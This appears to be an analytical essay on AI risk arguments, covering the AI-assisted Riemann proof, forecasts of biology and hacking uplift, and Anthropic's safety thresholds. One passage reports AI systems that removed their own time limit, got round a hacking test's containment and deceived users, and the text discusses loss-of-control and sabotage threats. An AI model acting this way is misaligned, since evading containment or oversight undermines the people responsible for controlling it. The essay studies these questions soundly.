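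Mathematicians and philosophers raised complaints similar to De Toffoli and Duede's in the 1970s, when a computer helped prove that four colours are enough for any map. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston argued that the point of mathematics is human understanding. So De Toffoli and Duede did not invent their standard to belittle AI. But the standard concerns what a proof is worth to people, and a proof can be worth little to them even if finding it took extraordinary ability.

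Others think the ability is what matters. Yates expects people to look back on the result as the point when they understood that AI had surpassed them at what may be the hardest kind of thinking. He compares it to Move 37, a move AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that when AI solves a few famous problems out of many, they may simply be the ones that suit it. He considers that explanation much less plausible here because people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long before.

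The case that AI has overtaken people also has gaps. Alpöge chose the initial approach and steered the early work, though he says that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. The result shows that a mathematician working with Claude could do what no mathematician had managed alone, but it is weaker evidence of what Claude could do by itself. Finding proofs is also only part of mathematics. In a lecture that summer, before either Millennium result, Terence Tao urged his colleagues to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. He described AI's record at explaining mathematics as "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush the interesting ones.

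Mathematicians have started to work through this proof, with a lot of help from AI. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in the language of ordinary number theory, but doesn't fully prove any of them. If later versions fill those gaps, the proof will have much of what De Toffoli and Duede find missing, and AI will have supplied a good part of it.

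AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the achievement but will withhold the $1 million prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

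## How the misjudgment enters arguments about AI risk

Within days of the Riemann proof, people were citing it as evidence that AI might soon destroy humanity, and also as evidence that AI was still a narrow tool. Mistaken ideas about which tasks need intelligence enter arguments about risk in four common forms:

- The system lacks general intelligence, so it cannot be very dangerous.
- It fails at something a child can do, so nobody need fear its other abilities.
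- It has done a milestone task, so general and dangerous AI must be near.
- It has done a task that people once named as a warning sign, and nothing terrible followed, so the sign meant nothing.

All of these arguments are reassuring except the argument from a milestone, which is alarming. How strong each one is depends on the danger in question, because some dangers require much broader abilities than others.

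### How much ability each threat needs

The following ratings are rough, but they show how widely the requirements differ:

| Threat | What the AI would need | What people could supply |
|---|---|---|
| An automated system makes a mistake while running something important | No particular ability | The decision to rely on it |
| Criminals or spies use AI to break into computers | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Targets, money and a motive |
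| Someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon | Specialist knowledge of biology | Laboratory work |
| AI speeds up AI research faster than developers can make the results safe | Programming, mathematics and some research judgement | Computing power and the rest of the judgement |
| People permanently lose control of AI | Planning, persuasion, hacking and the ability to cope with opposition | Physical work, perhaps without knowing whom it is for |

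The first threat is easy to overlook because it comes from a lack of ability. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missile launches and raised an alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false.

Loss of control is at the other extreme. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky fears future systems that can think and plan better than the cleverest people. Opponents would try to stop such a system in ways nobody had listed in advance, so one outstanding skill would hardly be enough. But the system would not have to match people at everything, because it could pay somebody to do physical tasks it couldn't do itself, such as folding a shirt.

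A narrow system could also contribute to a threat it couldn't carry out itself. One that was good only at AI research might help build a successor with all the abilities in the last row. Much of the debate about the Riemann proof is really about this possibility.

### Reassurance from what AI cannot do

Anyone who argues that a system is safe because it lacks general intelligence must assume that great harm requires general intelligence. That assumption is false for misuse. In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread by itself through companies' networks and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. It could do little except copy itself and scramble data, and the people who wrote it supplied all the intelligence the attack needed.

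The argument is much better when the danger is loss of control. Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make a careful version of it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is incoherent as usually described. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and expect its largest effects on society to take decades.

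But they still think AI could cause harm. They discuss accidents, misuse and systems that pursue the wrong goals, and they want governments to make society more resilient to catastrophes. They dispute which precautions make sense, because they think drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Gary Marcus also accepts the premise but not the conclusion. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he denies that artificial general intelligence has arrived. Yet in 2023 he urged the US Senate to regulate the much weaker AI of that time, and he still thinks AI is too untrustworthy for many uses.

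The best-known argument from AI's failures at tasks a child can do comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In May 2024 he wrote that people needed at least a hint of how to design a machine smarter than a house cat before they rushed to work out how to control machines much smarter than themselves. That October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon becoming powerful enough to threaten people was "complete B.S." He has often pointed out in talks that any ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher without practice, while robots cannot.

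LeCun chose these examples because a failure at a task like doing the dishes was relevant to the danger he was discussing. He thought a machine would need to plan and understand the physical world before it could threaten humanity, and that language models could do neither well. He also expected machines to surpass people eventually, and thought engineers could design them to be safe.

An AI's inability to load a dishwasher is not relevant to most of the risks it might pose. Concluding from it that the AI's other abilities are nothing to fear assumes that abilities arrive in a fixed order, as they roughly do in children. A child who can't yet stack plates can't break into a bank's network. Applying this human pattern to AI was already doubtful in 2024. By November 2026, a language model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while robots still struggled with housework.

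### The Riemann hypothesis as a canary

Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that shortly after Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Coal miners used to take canaries underground as a warning because carbon monoxide overcomes a small bird before it overcomes a person. In the longer version that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as the canary for three decades.

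The Riemann hypothesis has long featured in discussions of AI risk, but mostly in a different role. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly due to Minsky, in which people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. Yudkowsky discussed the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a version of it in *Superintelligence* (2014).

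The Riemann hypothesis scenario is a warning that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal and no limits on how to pursue it might treat people as raw material. The hypothesis suits the story because it is so hard that more computing power would always seem useful. The story doesn't imply that an AI able to prove the hypothesis is dangerous, since the AI in it could kill everyone and never find a proof.

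Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him as saying in 2024 that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had meant to cite a 2019 post by Scott Alexander as another example, but found that Alexander had written about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. So at least one person had named this warning sign before the event, but there is little evidence that people had agreed on it for three decades.

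Sutherland's remark seems to rest on how hard the problem is for people. Yudkowsky has a better argument, based on method. He thinks the techniques that made AI this good at mathematics should make it good at anything that can be definitely tested, including building better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but most of the work of enrichment comes early, and the same process can do the rest.

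Häggström reasons similarly. He argues that mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, the fields in which AI has improved enormously over the past year, have much in common with AI research. He therefore thinks the best systems may be only months from starting recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one.

One reply is that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, granted this but added that radically more efficient AI methods might then also be easier to find than everyone thinks. This fairly answers anyone who feels safe because AI research is hard, since people who badly overestimated the difficulty of one problem may have done the same with the other. But it doesn't show that the two are equally easy. Lean can check a proof step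 by step, while testing a new training method may require an expensive training run, and a method that works on small models may fail on large ones.

Researchers can also measure AI's effect on AI research directly. These measurements are better evidence than any theorem, but they are mixed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) cites a METR assessment that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. At OpenAI, however, agents completed fewer than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

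### The case that the proof was narrow

Marcus calls the proof amazing but thinks people have misread it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician with expertise in AI, guided Claude for months. They also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus likens the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which didn't lead to much else.

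His point about Lean is strong against people who expect the same progress everywhere. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who limited his claim to things that can be tested, since a break-in can be tested without a library of theorems. The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of the case because Claude is a general-purpose model.

Marcus had been more cautious in October, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind them could be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean with no generality, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. The Riemann proof has the same problem because, according to Häggström, Alpöge used a model that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders could not test what else it could do.

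Before anyone had such a proof, Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math* (2026) that how to judge it would depend on what the solution looked like. It might connect two existing fields. When the number theorist Hugh Montgomery met the physicist Freeman Dyson by chance, he showed him a formula about the points that the Riemann hypothesis describes, and Dyson recognised it from work on the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A language model trained on both fields wouldn't need a chance meeting to find the link. But spotting such links is very different from ordinary office work, so a proof of this kind would tell us little about AI's wider abilities.

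The solution might instead require a new theory. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed two theories, which mathematicians had built over generations before anyone could connect them. Sanderson thought it would be surprising if an AI intelligent enough to build the right new theory by itself had no effect outside mathematics.

From what is known, the actual proof looks more like connecting fields. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas and bringing much of number theory together in one argument. Rubinstein has compiled a list of the published results that the Lean code draws on. But Alpöge also says that Claude's suggestions near the end left him in awe, and that he expected one of them to astonish other mathematicians. Until people understand the proof, they can't say how much new theory it contains.

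People's surprise at the result is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. Days before the announcement, the central Metaculus forecast for a proof was 2035, and Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. Mowshowitz reports that Claude itself estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The result therefore shows that forecasters had misjudged AI, the problem or both. It is evidence of danger only if dangerous systems are much more likely than harmless ones to produce such a proof, and the forecasts provide no evidence of that.

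Patel had also misjudged an earlier milestone. Three years before this interview, he asked Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a general intelligence, able to do anything people can. Sanderson correctly expected it to be one more benchmark. Students and machines can both train for many Olympiad problems.

### When nothing terrible follows

The reassuring argument from experience appears in Marcus's remark that people wrote that Deep Blue would change the world, and that it didn't. Critics of AI safety warnings often make the same point about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

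How much a quiet period should reassure anyone depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose that if a warning sign is valid, the chance of disaster is 10% a year, and that if it isn't, the chance is 1%. Someone who starts out thinking the sign is 50% likely to be valid should lower this only slightly after one quiet year:

0.90 × 0.50 / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.50) ≈ 48%

After five years without a disaster, the figure is still about 38%. If a valid sign had meant a 90% chance of disaster within a year, a single year without one would have cut the figure to about 9%. So people who predict a specific disaster in the short term deserve to lose credibility when nothing happens, but warnings of a modest risk over many years have hardly been tested yet.

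In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Alexander applies this worry to behaviour as well as skill. He writes that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to its users, do things its creators never wanted, and change its own code or break out of its test environment. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these, and hardly anyone was frightened. A program built to do research had removed a time limit on its own work, and a model taking a hacking test had got around the barriers meant to contain it.

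Each case had a dull explanation. The research program included a coding tool designed to fix any error, and running out of time counted as an error. The testers had told the model to hack and had set up its environment badly. Alexander accepts these explanations but worries that there may always be a dull explanation, so that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagines a future in which everybody knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape or deceive their makers, and treats this as a routine job for computer security.

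He admits he can't call this attitude wrong. Nobody should have concluded that intelligence was solved because ELIZA's first users confided in it, and a model that invents references hasn't turned evil. If people treated every odd behaviour as an emergency, they would soon stop listening to warnings.

But the dull explanations don't address whether a behaviour does harm, which depends on how often a system tries it and how well the system can carry it out. The model that got around its barriers in 2024 could solve hacking problems at high-school level but not at college level, so its attempt could have done little harm. The lack of harm was evidence that the model was weak, not that the behaviour didn't matter. The same tendency would be far more serious in GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score on a hacking test.

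### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky had predicted the muted reaction in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with a 1960s experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. The smoke was reported by 75% of students who sat alone, but by only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. People who are unsure how to react look at others, who are also trying to appear calm.

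Yudkowsky thinks smoke is often better evidence of fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are tests or faults. But an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argued that no achievement in AI would have this effect before general intelligence arrived. At a conference, he had asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. The forecast held, but a language model passed that mark soon after the two years ended, in 2019.

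So there is no contradiction in Yudkowsky calling the Riemann proof a canary, because a canary provides evidence that people can interpret differently. Reactions to the proof did differ. Häggström wrote that it filled him with fear, while Marcus noted that Anthropic's share price had barely moved. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, named P versus NP as the new "Final Boss" of mathematics. Häggström (2026) recalls in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that, less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told him AI was incapable of real creativity because no AI had ever come up with a question as good as Riemann's.

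The fire-alarm argument is weak because it can be used to defend a bad warning as easily as a good one. If no sign will ever convince everybody, then we can't judge a particular sign by how many people doubt it. People who cite a sign can avoid this problem by doing what the previous section recommended to sceptics, which is to say beforehand what the sign predicts and by when. Yudkowsky did this only in part, since he said which abilities should improve next but gave no date for the danger beyond "the unpredictably immediate future".

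### Rules of thumb and responsible scepticism

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argues that misjudging which tasks are hard for computers leads to some of the alarm about AI and some of the complacency. People who think reasoning is a separate skill that computers find easy expect success at chess to extend to running a company or a government. They then fear that politicians and generals will have no choice but to hand their decisions to machines. People who consider robotics hard make the opposite mistake and see no hurry to prepare for its effects on jobs and safety. Computer vision looked just as hard shortly before its breakthrough, although most of the ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s.

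He advises preparing for technologies that already exist instead of trying to predict breakthroughs, because new abilities take a long time to spread. Factories, for example, took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. This is sensible advice about jobs, where the effects depend on thousands of employers changing how they work. It helps much less against misuse, because a criminal can use a new model to break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to adopt it.

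The philosopher Dan Williams tries to set out what a sceptic can still reasonably believe. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three forecasts: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. He is sceptical of all three because extraordinary events are rare, and these would add up to the largest and fastest change in history.

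A responsible sceptic, in Williams's sense, doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities they plainly have, announce that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. This rules out most of the reassuring arguments above. Williams also concedes that the believers have often forecast better than their critics. In a 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and it won in July 2025.

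He thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. They could still be right about direction, which he considers hugely important. But being right about direction is a low standard. Simon was right about the direction of computer chess in 1957, though the date he predicted was 30 years too early. What a government should do this year depends a great deal on speed.

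Williams's second argument is harder to answer. None of the reasons for scepticism is conclusive, so a sceptic must accept that the believers may be right about speed too, and even a modest chance of that should weigh heavily in collective decisions. That chance most strongly supports precautions that would be worth taking anyway, such as repairing vulnerable software, which criminals need only one strong skill to exploit. Halting all large training runs makes sense only if superintelligence is a year away, so the case for it depends much more on how likely the believers are to be right.

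## Biology and hacking: expert threat assessments compared with results

Experts on biological weapons and computer security have made some forecasts about AI that are specific enough to check. In biology, they expected AI to take years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test, and to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

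In April 2025 the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in laboratory experiments. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the test. They often drew on problems from their own work and tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine.

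Guessing doesn't help much either. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and test-takers must pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). With five statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 32. Virologists could take 15 to 30 minutes over a question and consult anything except colleagues and language models, but they got only 21.1% of the text-only questions right (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities (METR, 2026).

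The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, had surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters a few months earlier. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most respondents predicted that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test only after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had matched that team by April 2025.

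The experts also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had matched the top team. By these estimates, a fivefold increase in risk had arrived at least five years earlier than the experts had expected.

AI Frontiers went further and argued that chatbots with a virologist's skills increase the risk "by orders of magnitude". Previously, only a few hundred people from top virology programmes had such skills, and none had wanted to start a pandemic, whereas hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. But this argument works only if a chatbot that can answer a virologist's questions also lets its users do a virologist's work.

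### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

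All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions for reaching them. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a safer stand-in virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Scientists who did not know which participants had used AI judged the results.

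Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 forecasters to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
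| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they thought nearly a third of beginners would succeed without any AI. Minsky's claim about self-knowledge may explain this, since someone who has done a procedure hundreds of times no longer notices most of what it involves. They forecast a fairly modest gain from AI, of 10 percentage points. Because there were only 17 virologists, the difference between them and the other groups could also be partly due to chance. The trial's organisers also overestimated success, planning for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

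Novices gain much more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

So experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test of expertise, and overestimated how much that expertise would help a beginner in the lab. Both errors are easy to make for anyone used to judging people. A person who can work out why a virologist's experiment failed has almost certainly spent years in laboratories, so a high score from a person is good evidence of practical skill. A language model can learn the answers without doing any lab work, and it can pass on only what words and pictures can convey.

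Written tests also tend to be tidier than laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because tests based on published charts may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work.

### How much a small trial can show

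Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that so few people succeeded that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts implied a ratio of 27 / 12, or 2.25, which falls inside that interval, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled a beginner's chances.

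The results rule out the success rates that people expected. If 27% of beginners with AI could finish, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be roughly one in a million. A gain of 15 percentage points is also implausible, because the results are compatible with a gain of about seven points at most. For estimating danger, the gain in percentage points matters more than the ratio of success rates, since doubling a very small chance still leaves most beginners unable to do the work.

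The rest of the data suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including the core task of keeping human cells alive, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

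### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

Many people explain the result by tacit knowledge, Polanyi's term for what people know but find hard to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

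Other results from the trial count against this explanation. Specialists had expected beginners to struggle to keep cells alive because the task relies on tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half managed it without AI or a teacher.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills and that governments should not count on inexperience to prevent them.

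Active Site's trial supports the expert threat assessments more on individual skills than on whole projects, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks. A determined attacker could take much longer than the 156 hours participants had, but would also have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, and combine the separate tasks into one project. Active Site provided the materials and laboratory for participants.

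Bad advice from the models may explain as much of the participants' failure as poor manual skill does. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found when they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. One of the core tasks began with choosing the right materials and method, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

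Counting only the people who chose correctly raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 12 of 56 (21%) to 12 of 29 (41%). These people may also have been more careful in the lab, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, models that outscored most virologists on a written test were often wrong about a step that someone could do entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

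Participants may also have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret them. In Zhang's study, AI working alone often beat novices who were using it, so the novices failed to get its best answers or didn't accept them. One of the trial's organisers argues on METR's website that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together, so they may understate what practised users could do. However, participants who used AI more were no better at keeping cells alive. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that newer models cope better with poorly written questions, which would make users' skill less important.

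*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial can't test this because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

### Forecasts after the trial

If wrong advice held the AI group back, newer models should help beginners more, and a repeat of the trial would test this. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, which had only eight and ten participants. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during it. The organiser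 who wrote for METR wants a trial of this kind about every six months.

After learning the results, forecasters still expected little change, predicting that 7% of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, and may have overcorrected. The experts who expected AI to match a team of virologists only after 2030 had also assumed slow progress.

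Most forecasters changed their estimates only slightly, if at all. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it, would raise their estimate to 0.7%.

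That starting figure of 0.3% casts doubt on the earlier 1.5%. When these forecasters gave it, o3 had already matched the top team of virologists, and respondents in the first study had put the risk at 1.5% if an AI did that. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. But it suggests that experts had treated the virology test as a milestone task, imagining that an AI able to pass it would also have many other abilities. Once a real model had passed, it was easier to see what it still couldn't do.

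Nobody will be able to check the risk estimates themselves for a long time, because five years without such an epidemic is likely whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance is about 98.5% at the lower risk and about 93% at the higher one.

The median expert in the first study also thought precautions could remove most of the added danger. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk would be 1.25%. It would fall to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

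Automation could eventually make the difficulty of laboratory work less of a barrier without improving anyone's skills. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, based partly on interviews with 21 experts, Teran describes automated laboratories that reduce the need for years of hands-on training. For now, even advanced automated laboratories usually need a person to help with the physical work.

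### Hacking

No formal survey from before 2026 seems to have asked security experts when AI would match a skilled hacker. AI Frontiers predicted in April 2025 that AI would "in all likelihood" reach expert level in hacking soon, but gave no date. The closest thing to a testable forecast is a trend estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

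When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave the model only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security professionals thought the reaction was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) added that getting results from such models depended on people who could direct them and check their work.

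In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes between two skills an attacker needs, finding a software flaw and exploiting it to make the software do something its owner never allowed. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. AISI's tests also showed a large improvement. Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed that attack.

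The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations searching for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

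For a while, hacking followed the same pattern as biology. The models were impressive but helped their users little. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five points for people with technical skills, but most of the differences in the trial could have been chance. Nobody seems to have recorded forecasts of the trial, so we can't tell from it whether experts had overrated AI's help with hacking as they did in biology.

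The pattern did not last. RAND published its mostly reassuring trial on May 28, 2026, and a follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, on June 25. In the follow-up, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents directly with people and found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely accessible than the 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so an agent can carry out most of an attack itself, whereas in biology someone still has to do the laboratory work. It therefore matters less in hacking whether the user understands the AI's advice.

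## Safety thresholds defined by human skill

AI companies use threat assessments like these to set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Many thresholds define the dangerous level by comparing the AI with a person, such as a specialist or a researcher, so they can contain the same mistakes experts made about the virology test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the thresholds also matter outside the companies.

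### From a definition to a safeguard

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans in response |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use them | Filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model |
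| New chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Equally strong protections covering more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers |
| Misaligned AI (AI acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Regular reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
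| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Far stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of the models' behaviour |

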